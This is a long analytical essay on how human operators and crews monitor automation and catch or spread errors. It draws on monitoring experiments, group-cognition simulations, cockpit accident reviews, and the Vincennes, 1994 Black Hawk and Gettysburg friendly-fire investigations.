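The Berlin task records whether a person opened the data, but not whether they understood them. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, found that this difference can matter. They asked students to search images of circuit boards for scratches, bad soldering and cracked components. The images were blurred except for a small window that the student moved with a mouse, so the computer could record where each person looked and for how long.

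Half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images. Panda missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

The 42 students in the final analysis uncovered nearly all of each image, whether they worked alone or after the robot. Both groups also spent about the same time searching and said they had tried equally hard. But the students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, compared with 3.3 for those who had the robot's marks. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot kept moving the window routinely but paid less attention to what it revealed.

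If so, a count of clicks or glances can miss some of the loss. But the evidence is not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, without any effect of teamwork. The students with the robot had seen 240 images without a single unmarked defect, so such defects seemed almost never to occur. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people working alone miss far more targets when targets are rare. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving students working alone boards with equally few defects.

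The students who followed the robot still caught two-thirds of the defects it missed, which raised the share of defects found in the last 80 images from 79% to about 93%. Using these students as second checkers was much better than having no second checker, even though seeing the first checker's results causes particular problems.

### When checking less makes sense

The word "loafing" implies that people should have checked more. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to this kind of assumption in automation research in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003). He argued that an operator with several jobs should look only rarely at a system that rarely fails, so even an operator who divides attention optimally will miss some failures. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher has to show that they looked less often than they should have, not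 just that they missed a failure.

The objection is fairly strong for the 2016 experiment. The automated system made no errors in 144 diagnoses, and every check took time from two other jobs. A lone operator who checked 78% of the diagnoses may have been checking too much.

But all the participants supervised equally reliable automation, so its reliability can't explain why those with partners checked less. To apply Moray's reasoning to a partner, suppose that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that missing a wrong one loses 300 points, and that each check loses one point of work on the other jobs (all invented figures). A check saves a lone operator an average of three points, so a lone operator should check every diagnosis. If a partner already checks 78% of them, a second check saves an average of only 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 points, less than the one point it loses.

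Each partner can reason the same way. If they can't agree on who will check, the stable outcome is for each to check two-thirds of the diagnoses, because at that rate a partner does equally well by checking or skipping. One diagnosis in nine then goes unchecked, whereas the lone operator would have checked them all.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, after a 1985 paper of that name by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. With the same figures, five people who can't coordinate leave about 25% of the diagnoses unchecked, and eleven leave about 30%. The calculation doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or careless, and it may describe the students listening to the seizure as well as it describes people watching a display.

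The partners could do much better by agreeing that one will check everything or that each will check half. The Berlin participants couldn't make such an agreement because the experimenters had told them not to talk, but a real crew can assign the checking.

Individual feedback gives a person a reason to check even when a partner has probably done so. Both a lazy person and a calculating one should respond to that, so the feedback doesn't show whether the participants were loafing or calculating. Either way, a commander who wants two full checks has to make each one worthwhile for the person doing it.

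Moray's argument applies less well to air defense, where a missed error can kill hundreds of people. If the missed diagnosis in the example lost 30,000 points instead of 300, a second check would be worth 66 points, and skipping it would be a mistake. But the calculation requires operators to know how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and someone who has seen correct labels for months may underestimate both.

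### From students to a warship

The participants in the Berlin experiments were mostly students who had just learned the task and had little at stake. Military operators have trained for longer and know what a mistake could do, which should reduce loafing, but they also work longer shifts with people they trust, which might increase it. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the circuit-board researchers expected motivation to fall further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Like Bunn, they warned that a test may hide the problem if people know they are being tested.

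Partners in the experiments were not allowed to talk, which made the results easier to interpret because neither could mislead or distract the other. But they also couldn't ask whether the other had checked, or feel embarrassed at having to say no. Allowing people to talk could either increase or reduce checking overall.

The raw data were also unusually easy to check. Two clicks showed whether a diagnosis was right, so every possible error was equivalent to a checkable picture error. On a ship, an operator may have to consult a flight schedule or ask a colleague about the aircraft's radar signals. Operators are presumably more tempted to leave a check to someone else when it takes more work, though effort hardly matters for an uncheckable picture error.

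No published experiment seems to have measured this with trained air-defense crews. Researchers could seat operators at separate consoles with identical air pictures and tell some of them that a colleague is checking the same tracks. The consoles would log each time an operator called up the sensor data behind a label. Given the circuit-board results, the researchers would also have to count how many wrong labels each operator caught. The sessions should last as long as a real watch and contain few errors. Some operators should expect feedback on their own work, while others expect only a score for the crew.

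Whether operators speak up about an error they notice needs a separate test. An actor on the voice circuit could report that an aircraft is descending while every screen shows it climbing. Eye trackers would record who looked at the altitude, and the researchers could time the first objection with two, five or eleven people on the circuit. If most people who had seen the correct altitude kept quiet, asking the crew to watch more closely would not help.

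Objections to correct labels would matter in both tests, because operators who expect a personal record of every error they miss may protect themselves by questioning everything. If the tests counted only the errors caught, this could look like an improvement.

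## Whether talk within a crew corrects a wrong picture or spreads it

The partners in the Berlin experiments had to work in silence, but the people in a combat information center talk constantly. When an operator misreads a track's altitude and announces the wrong number over the headsets, any colleague with the right one on screen can object, but colleagues may also believe the report and repeat it. Hutchins saw Navy navigation teams catch each other's slips by listening, but in a computer simulation he built, groups that communicated more could become harder to correct.

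### Groups as communicating networks

Hutchins presented the simulation in a 1991 chapter, *The Social Organization of Distributed Cognition*, and again in *Cognition in the Wild*. Each member of a simulated group is a small network of connected units, and each unit stands for one possible belief about the situation. In an air-defense version, one unit might be "the aircraft is descending" and another "the aircraft is a fighter". The more active a unit is, the more strongly that member holds the belief.

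A link between two units stands for support or conflict between the beliefs they represent. Active units raise the activity of the units they support and lower the activity of those they conflict with, until the pattern settles into an interpretation, a set of beliefs that fit together fairly well. Smart, Sycara and Richardson give a medical example from a similar model in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*. A sore throat and swollen lymph nodes raise the activity of "bacterial infection", which then suppresses "viral infection".

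Even a network on its own shows confirmation bias, the tendency to keep a first interpretation and discount evidence against it. Once "fighter" is active, it inhibits "airliner", so later evidence for an airliner has to overcome that inhibition.

According to *Shared Understanding*, a review of research on cooperative work, Hutchins varied the evidence each network received and four features of the communication between networks: the pattern of connections, the beliefs they could pass on, the timing of messages, and persuasiveness (how strongly a belief in one network affects the beliefs of another).

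Networks that don't communicate often settle on different interpretations if they differ in their evidence, links or starting beliefs, so the group as a whole considers more than one possibility. In a passage that a blog reprinted in 2020 as *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, Hutchins writes that as persuasiveness rises, the networks move faster and in clusters toward the available interpretations, and once there they respond only a little to new evidence.

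The timing of communication also matters. Smart and colleagues report that networks that communicated from the outset usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks. Communication pushed each network toward agreement with the others before the outside evidence had much effect.

A crew should not necessarily keep quiet for as long as possible. Hutchins also found that keeping several interpretations open makes it harder to reach a decision, and a ship that may be under attack needs one.

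### Three operators and one misread number

A much simpler model than Hutchins's can show why the order of looking and talking matters. In this model, each of three operators has a score, which is positive if they think a track is a fighter and negative if they think it is an airliner. Operator A misreads the altitude, which adds 4 points to A's score. Each operator also finds one true sign of an airliner, worth −3 points: a civil IFF code for A, a commercial radar signal for B, and an entry in the flight schedule for C. The evidence adds up to 4 − 9 = −5, so a crew that counted each piece once would decide on "airliner".

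In a round of talk, all three announce their scores, and each adds half of each colleague's score to their own. (All these figures are invented.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Look first:** after the misreading and the true signs | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| Then after one round of talk | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| **Talk first:** after the misreading and two rounds of talk | +6 | +5 | +5 |
| Then after the true signs | +3 | +2 | +2 |

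Given the same evidence, the operators all reach the right answer if they look before talking and the wrong one if they talk first. When A speaks first, B and C have no evidence of their own yet, so they adopt part of A's score and announce it. A then treats their agreement as new support. After two rounds, a misreading worth 4 points has grown to a total of 16 across the crew, more than the true signs can outweigh.

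A wrong picture spreads less when operators are less swayed by each other. If each operator added only a fifth of the others' scores, B and C would finish at about −1.2, and only A would still believe there was a fighter. It would also help if operators reported facts instead of conclusions. If B had said "I haven't checked", A could hardly have counted B's opinion as a second sighting.

Hutchins also tried giving one network authority over the rest. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*, another reprinted passage from the book, the authority receives reports from all the other networks, but they don't communicate with one another. It adopts the interpretation with the most weight of opinion behind it, although a persuasive member has more influence. In the example, a captain who added up the three private scores after everyone had looked would get −5 and choose "airliner". The arrangement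 fails if the reports don't arrive, and Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which someone understood the situation but the person in charge never learned of it. An open voice circuit is closer to the version in which everyone hears everyone from the start.

Later simulations also suggest that members of a group can trust each other too much. *Collective Cognition*, by Smart, Huynh and colleagues, describes a simulation by Glinton and colleagues in which some members receive unreliable sensor readings and announce any change of mind to their neighbors. A member changes its mind when it is more than 80% sure. A single report is therefore enough to convince an undecided member that treats its neighbor's reports as 85% reliable, and that member's announcement may then convince the next. In one illustration, nine readings convince only one member, but a tenth sets off a chain that converts the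 whole network. Such chains were smaller in hierarchical networks than in most others. When members gave each other's reports very little weight, almost no conclusions spread, including correct ones.

Some stubbornness may be useful. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning*, a moderate bias toward existing beliefs often helped simulated groups learn, because they kept considering alternatives instead of settling on one immediately. A stronger bias split the groups into camps. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) return to the same kind of model in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*. An operator who is slow to give up their own interpretation of the display could be valuable when the rest of the crew has just agreed.

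The evidence from people is more limited than the evidence from simulations. Hutchins cites a 1982 experiment by Buckhout in which groups of eyewitnesses jointly described a suspect. Their descriptions were more complete than those of individuals but contained more false details, many of them stereotyped. The simulations also leave out operators' ability to check what they hear, for example by looking at the altitude after hearing "descending". Smart and colleagues acknowledge that people seek out information, whereas the members of their model only react to what they receive.

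### Facts that only one person has

Talk might still be worthwhile despite spreading an occasional mistake if it also brought out facts that some members lacked. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether talk brings out such facts. Students read about candidates for an election, discussed them in groups and chose one. The experimenters divided the information so that the best candidate did not look best to anyone before the discussion, a design now known as a hidden profile.

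For example, suppose four facts favor candidate A and three favor candidate B. All three members of a group know the three facts about B and the same one fact about A. Each member also knows a different one of the remaining three facts about A. Each therefore sees three points for B and two for A, but if they pooled their facts, they would find that A leads four to three.

When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. With a hidden profile, where each member had only part of the information, only about 18% did. Members tended to focus on facts everyone already knew and facts that supported their existing preferences.

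A crew is more likely to mention a fact that everyone knows than one that only one member knows, partly because more people can bring it up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time. A fact known to everyone comes up 66% of the time in a crew of three (1 − 0.7³) and 98% of the time in a crew of eleven. Adding people who all know the same things makes those things more likely to come up, but not a fact that only one person knows.

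*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had full information. Repetition seems to make this worse. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were less likely to switch to the better option when the group repeated shared facts.

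A shared display largely removes the problem of people working from different facts. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes a near-collision that occurred without one. An airliner's collision-avoidance system ordered its pilots to descend just after the controller had told them to keep a smaller plane in sight and stay clear of it. The controller couldn't see the system's commands and didn't expect the descent. The planes passed about 200 feet apart.

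But if the display has already given everyone the same facts, talk has less to add. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. By analogy, operators who read the same wrong label to each other can talk for a long time without getting closer to the truth. The useful contributions will come from whoever has the electronic warfare receiver, the flight schedule or a radio reply.

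Familiarity may make a warship's crew worse at correcting a wrong picture on a shared display. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of students a crime to solve. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers did best, apparently because they combined their separate opinions. Groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had unique clues. Crew members at a shared display know each other well and all see the same evidence. But a study of students solving a mystery is not enough to conclude that crews should be made up of strangers.

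A fact can be on every operator's screen without every operator knowing it. With dozens of tracks to watch, only one operator may have noticed that a particular aircraft is climbing. The others don't know this, and the colleague who misread the altitude believes something false. The hidden profile can then return even though everyone's display shows the same information. But here anyone who hears the disagreement can settle it by checking the display.

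### Saying it, and being heard

Somebody still has to voice the disagreement, often to a superior. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Airliner crews are a useful comparison because one pilot flies while the other is assigned to watch for mistakes and object to them.

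Investigators identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers, who rank below the captain, made 54 of them. The errors that went unchallenged were serious. The NTSB had already named 53 of them as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing to it.

Crews let some kinds of error pass much more often than others.

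| Type of error | Errors identified | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedural | 73 | 11 | 15% |

(The true shares may be higher, because the records didn't always show whether anyone had objected.)

A tactical decision error is a bad choice or a failure to change the plan, such as continuing a landing approach that the captain should abandon. To challenge it, a first officer has to conclude that the captain is wrong, pick a moment to speak, and risk appearing to question the captain's authority. An error such as leaving a transponder off is easier to challenge because whether it is on is not a matter of judgment. Most of the unchallenged decision errors were also omissions. A captain's failure to act gives the first officer no cue to speak, so the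 first officer may wait, hoping the captain will act soon.

If the same pattern holds on a warship, operators should find it easier to correct a misread altitude number on a screen than a captain's judgment that an attack has begun. That judgment may rest on the misread altitude.

The NTSB could not tell whether the monitoring pilots had missed the errors or had noticed them and kept quiet. Better displays might help with the first problem but would do little for the second. The review also can't show how often monitoring fails, because flights on which the first officer speaks up and the captain listens seldom end in accidents.

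Cockpit recordings suggest that crews are seldom completely silent about danger. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) studied transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Crew members raised a danger in all but two of the accidents. On average, they did so in about 14% of their turns in the conversation.

This is compatible with the NTSB's findings because Noort and colleagues included any warning about a hazard, such as birds or smoke, while the NTSB looked for objections to particular mistakes. A first officer can mention the weather several times without ever telling the captain to stop the approach.

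The recordings show that speaking up is often not enough. On one flight that ended in a stall, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew was looking for a strobe light near the runway. In 33 of the accidents, crew members ignored or dismissed warnings more than once. In another 82, the crew responded favorably to every warning, but some warnings came too late or concerned a fault nobody could fix.

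Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains. That is plausible, but their statistics are inconsistent. They report a p-value of 0.002 for an F of 1.345, which in their sample would correspond to about 0.25. The link between poor listening and less speaking up is statistically sounder but weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between flights.

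Crews on the recordings spoke up less after about 1981, when airlines began training them to communicate better. The training may have failed, or it may have prevented some crashes, and those flights would then be missing from the sample.

Trainee air traffic controllers also reported being less willing than others to question a colleague's decisions, according to the National Research Council. People who do speak up may do so too gently. In 1972, an Eastern Airlines jet was sinking toward the Florida Everglades while its crew investigated a warning light. The controller only asked how things were going and did not warn them about their altitude.

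Talk can correct a crew's wrong picture when somebody listens. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) analyzed 412 incidents and found that listening to concerns helped teams recover an accurate view of the situation, which made the incidents less severe. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) distinguishes between engaging with a concern, by acting on it or working out what it means, and merely acknowledging it, as when a captain answers "okay" to a warning and carries on.

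### Could a crew do without the talk?

Talk is almost the only way to correct a reading error. Unless the operator who made the error looks again or the captain reads the number, a colleague has to point it out. A silent crew would spread fewer false reports, but the captain would have to do all the reading, which the crew is there to share.

How well the remedy works depends on several people doing their part. Suppose five colleagues hear a false altitude. Each has a 20% chance of looking at the right number in time, half of those who see it say so, and the captain is open to objections 80% of the time. If the colleagues act independently, the chance of a correction is

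0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 33%

With ten colleagues it rises to 52%. But if the original five always spoke up when they saw the right number, it would be 54%, so removing their reluctance would do slightly more good than doubling the audience. No audience could raise it above 80%, because a captain who has stopped listening is a common-cause failure for every objection. (These figures are also invented, and they leave out the colleagues who support the false report, as some did on the *Vincennes*.)

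The case for talking is strongest when someone has misread the picture. Talk helps less when the picture itself contains a wrong label that everyone can see, because colleagues who only repeat the label add confidence but no evidence, as B and C did in the example. Hutchins's result is therefore most worrying for errors in the picture.

To find out which effect is larger in a real crew, researchers would have to count changes of mind in both directions. In one set of crews, trained operators could privately log an identity for each track before the voice circuit opened and again afterward. If talk corrects more errors than it spreads, more operators will switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A second set of crews would have an open circuit from the start, and operators in a third set would report only to the captain. Every crew would receive the same true clue late in the scenario.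 If Hutchins's simulation applies to people, the crews that talked from the start should be the slowest to respond to it. If talk mainly corrects errors, the crews whose operators couldn't hear each other should leave the most reading errors uncorrected.

Logging an answer might make people look more carefully, so some crews should log one only at the end. Researchers could also use recordings of ordinary watches to compare each spoken report with the data on the screen at that moment and count how often false reports were corrected, repeated or left unanswered. Accident records can't provide these counts because they leave out most cases where somebody objected in time.

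## What military crews did when the picture or its reading was wrong

Accident investigations are nearly the only public evidence of how trained crews with real missiles handled a wrong picture, though we can't calculate error rates from them. The investigations of three American shootdowns are detailed enough for us to examine who could see the data, what the display showed, who noticed a conflict and what happened to any objection. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner. In 1994, two fighters shot down two U.S. Army helicopters over Iraq, and in 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two jets from its own strike group.

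### A climbing airliner reported as descending

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft's position, height and IFF replies. Investigators could also reconstruct which buttons the operators had pressed and what their consoles had shown. The table compares that record with the spoken reports, using figures from the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. Distances are in nautical miles.

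| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Labeled it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 06:50 | Civil IFF code, plus one brief military reply on a single set | Reported an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Reported range and altitude correctly |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | Gave the last correct altitude at about this time |
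| Next 20 seconds | Still climbing | Reported that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Missiles hit |

The first error was in the track's identity. The identification supervisor's set picked up one reply in a code that Iranian F-14s used, so the supervisor announced an F-14 and entered that label. The military reply never recurred, and the ship's main radar system held only the civil code. Several people also heard a report of F-14 activity over their headsets and believed it came from the ship's signals-intelligence room, whose staff later denied making it. They may have heard the supervisor's report repeated and taken it for a second source.

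One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that removing the label would have changed much, because the track would have gone back to "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He may have been right about the label, but the officer's suggestion could also have led somebody to ask how to tell an airliner from an attacking fighter. One obvious way was to check its altitude, which several consoles showed.

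The second mistake was about altitude. One of the operators, the tactical information coordinator, began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and broke into the command voice circuit at every opening so that officers busy with the gunboats wouldn't forget about it. The reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile, which would bring a plane 11 miles away at 11,000 feet down on the ship. According to General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, the operator's own readout would have shown a steady climb.

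The captain's main adviser on air threats, the force anti-air warfare coordinator, sat at the captain's left. This officer could have seen the correct altitude on the console directly ahead, but passed the report of a descent to the captain without checking it. The officer later testified that data meant little at that moment. "I reacted to people," the officer said, referring to people who had been reliable in the past. The captain had a readout too, but usually left it to operators who were better trained to use it. The captain's large screen was set to the gunboats, and the large screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

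So three people had the correct altitude within reach, but two of them relied on what the third had said.

A fourth person might have caught the mistake. The captain had moved the ship's best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat and left the air-warfare coordinator's usual post to an officer with only on-the-job training. In Crist's view, this removed a double check on what the operators were reporting to the captain's trusted adviser.

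### Why the altitude was wrong

Two medical experts who advised the investigators thought stress might have led the operator to perceive what an attack should look like, which they called scenario fulfillment. The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a different explanation. The captain asked for an update on track 4474, a number the computer had taken from the airliner and reassigned to a U.S. Navy jet. The answer correctly described that jet, which was descending at 450 knots, rather than the airliner.

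The second explanation would make the mistake much harder for a colleague to catch. Someone who entered 4474 at another console would also see a descending aircraft and believe they had checked the report. They would discover the mistake only if they selected the airliner's symbol on the screen instead of entering the number. This might help explain why three other watchstanders supported the report, though the chairman wrote that investigators could never reconcile it with the recorded data.

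The picture showed the altitude correctly, but the crew misread it. The F-14 label was an error in the picture itself. The crew could have checked it, but the evidence against it was weaker than it looks now. A fighter can send a civil code, and the chairman thought the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft wasn't an F-14. The correct altitude could have made an attack look less likely, but it couldn't prove that the track was an airliner.

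The crew also had little time to correct the altitude reports. The chairman estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, while Crist described false reports during the final minute and forty seconds. The recorded times fit the shorter estimate better. The captain turned the key 38 seconds before the missiles hit. At about 380 knots, the airliner covered four miles in that time, so it was roughly 12 miles away when the captain decided to fire. The operator remembered reporting a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. If those distances are right, these reports came after the decision, and only an earlier one could have influenced it.

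The two reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The chairman thought it was unlikely to have settled the issue, while Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because a separate source of information, the electronic warfare receiver, had found no signals to support the identification. This gave the crew at least another minute, but the missing signals couldn't show what the aircraft was, and nobody used the extra time to identify it.

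The chairman accepted that a crew can't double-check every report during combat. He proposed that one of the two air-warfare coordinators confirm important reports, especially any that change the situation just before the captain fires. He also wanted the Navy to look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. More people could then have seen that the report was wrong, although one of them would still have had to say so.

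### Two helicopters the radar crew knew about

On April 14, 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was supporting both the fighters and the helicopters. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the U.S. General Accounting Office (GAO), drew on interviews with more than 160 people and a review of the military's own investigations.

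The crew of the AWACS radar aircraft knew the Black Hawks were in the area, but the fighter pilots didn't. The pilots were there to search the zone for hostile aircraft before other planes entered it. They found two radar contacts, tried to identify them electronically and failed. They reported this to the AWACS twice, but nobody aboard told them about the helicopters.

In the hidden-profile experiments, a useful fact often went unmentioned because only one person knew it. In this case, more than one member of the radar crew apparently knew the relevant fact, and the pilots' reports gave them two good reasons to mention it.

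The crew had to control aircraft on their way to and from the zone, coordinate in-flight refueling, warn of threats, and identify unknown aircraft. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that Air Force investigators blamed the crew for failing to exercise control. Scott Snook, who wrote a well-known book about the shootdown, attributed their inaction to diffusion of responsibility. One controller handled aircraft traveling to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. The helicopters had passed from one area into the other, so each controller could assume that a colleague was looking after them.

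That explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a controller who had forgotten about the helicopters would have been just as silent as one who was leaving them to someone else. If forgetting was the problem, a clearer division of duties might not have been enough without a reminder on the screen or from a colleague.

The radar aircraft also carried an Airborne Command Element, which represented the operation's air commander and had the authority to stop an encounter. The pilots were supposed to report unidentified aircraft to it, but they didn't. The Air Force's accident board left this failure out of its report because it had concluded that the command element already knew about the interception. If the board was right, the command element was one more observer that knew about the interception and didn't stop it.

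About a week earlier, an operations director had reminded pilots of the reporting rule. F-15 pilots had been pursuing an Iraqi aircraft when the command element on the radar aircraft, worried about a trap, told them to break off. They ignored the instruction at first.

### Two passes and one identification

The fighter pilots then had to identify the helicopters by sight. Each made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely they would see the markings, according to GAO. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds, a type Iraq flew. The wingman couldn't positively identify them but didn't tell the leader. Each pilot took the other to have confirmed the identification, the leader because the wingman didn't object, and the wingman because the leader had named the type with apparent confidence.

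A small calculation shows how much can depend on what silence means. Suppose a wingman on such a pass recognizes a friendly helicopter 30% of the time, mistakes it for an enemy 10% of the time, and can't tell 60% of the time. If the leader fires unless the wingman objects, the wingman fails to stop 70% of the leader's mistakes. If the leader fires only when the wingman says "I also see an enemy", just 10% get through. The wingman's eyesight and the two passes are the same in both cases. (The percentages are invented.)

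The stricter rule would also cause delays, because a wingman who can't recognize a friendly helicopter will often be unsure about an enemy one. The pilots might then have to make another pass or ask the radar aircraft. In this case they probably could have done either. Officials from the operation told GAO they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency.

The pilots wrongly believed that no friendly helicopters were there. This was a picture error they could have checked, because people they could reach by radio knew about the Black Hawks. They could not have checked it from the cockpit display alone, so the same error can be checkable or uncheckable depending on whether we count information held by colleagues. The leader's visual identification was closer to a reading error, because the leader looked at the right object and gave it the wrong name.

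The military made hundreds of changes after the shootdown. One was to list the Black Hawks' flight times in the daily order for air operations. Fighter pilots then had this previously missing information before takeoff and no longer depended on a controller to remember to mention it.

### The *Gettysburg* and its returning jets

The *Gettysburg* had arrived in the Red Sea only days before it fired on the jets. It was part of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group and was defending ships against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, 2024, it launched one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their jet. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

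The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" contacts, and the team in the combat information center believed they were enemy anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The investigation found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly (The Washington Times, 2025).

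The picture was wrong partly because of faulty equipment. TWZ reports that the ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old replies, and sometimes it didn't match replies with the tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability. The watchstanders didn't know it was faulty, so they would have taken a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft, even though the fault might have caused it.

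Several backups were weak on the same night. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead had radar problems. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Link 16 data link had been down for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone who believed this would have had little reason to suspect that a contact labeled "unknown" was a friendly aircraft.

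The IFF fault also affected other ships. A Navy officer told TWZ that the problem was "across the board", so it was a common-cause failure across the fleet as well as among the operators in one room. A second ship with the same fault might also have failed to identify the jets.

Even so, investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that watchstanders "failed to apply formal forceful backup". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague, including a superior, seems to be making a mistake. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists the lack of forceful backup on the cruiser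 among the causes.

The investigators mainly blamed the captain. They wrote that he had low situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, and that the team "was unable to help him regain it". This could mean that the watchstanders shared his mistaken picture and had nothing better to offer, or that some of them had doubts that they didn't voice or that the captain didn't take in.

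Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that people up and down the chain of command failed to spot red flags or voice concerns, and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This suggests that the crew sometimes missed problems and sometimes noticed them but didn't speak up. But the Navy removed large parts of the investigation before releasing it, and the public accounts don't show which watchstander saw what, so we can't tell whether the crew mainly needed to pay closer attention or be more willing to speak.

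### The lawyer who saw blue tracks

The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff known to have noticed the conflict. At 11:25 p.m. by the clock the military uses for operations, the lawyer saw "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, where somebody had earlier identified an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the strike group's battle watch captain, an officer on duty, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard.

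This is probably the best support for added watchers in any of the three cases. The lawyer noticed the problem, though a lawyer wouldn't normally be counted among the people checking aircraft identities. The warning almost certainly came too late for the first jet, but the cruiser fired its two missiles about a minute apart, which left time to pass the warning on and stop the second launch. According to Task & Purpose, investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it.

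On the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, even the lowest-ranked sailor could halt flight operations without asking anyone. The lawyer's observation had to reach people who could give an order, and they were still working out what had happened. Letting anyone in the strike group stop a ship from firing may not be the right policy, because the next unknown contact could be a real missile. A rule that any report of friendly fire suspends further shots at similar contacts might have saved time, but it could leave the ship exposed during a real attack.

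The people involved hadn't worked together much. The *Gettysburg* spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and didn't take part in planning that day's strikes. One strike-group official told investigators that the group never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. People who have rarely worked together may not know who has which information, or whose warnings to take seriously. But the watchstanders in the cruiser's combat information center presumably knew each other well, and they didn't correct the captain either.

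The crew's expectations may have mattered too. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they responded to American strikes sooner than the crew expected. Everyone in the room knew this, so they all had the same reason to interpret an unknown contact as a missile. Whaley and Kelly warned that this kind of shared mindset could link one person's error to the next.

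According to the investigators, the crew could have found this error in the picture by checking it. But some of the information that contradicted the picture may have been hard to use at the time. For example, a watchstander could discount the missing IFF reply only after learning that the equipment was faulty, and reports of the failures hadn't reached the right people.

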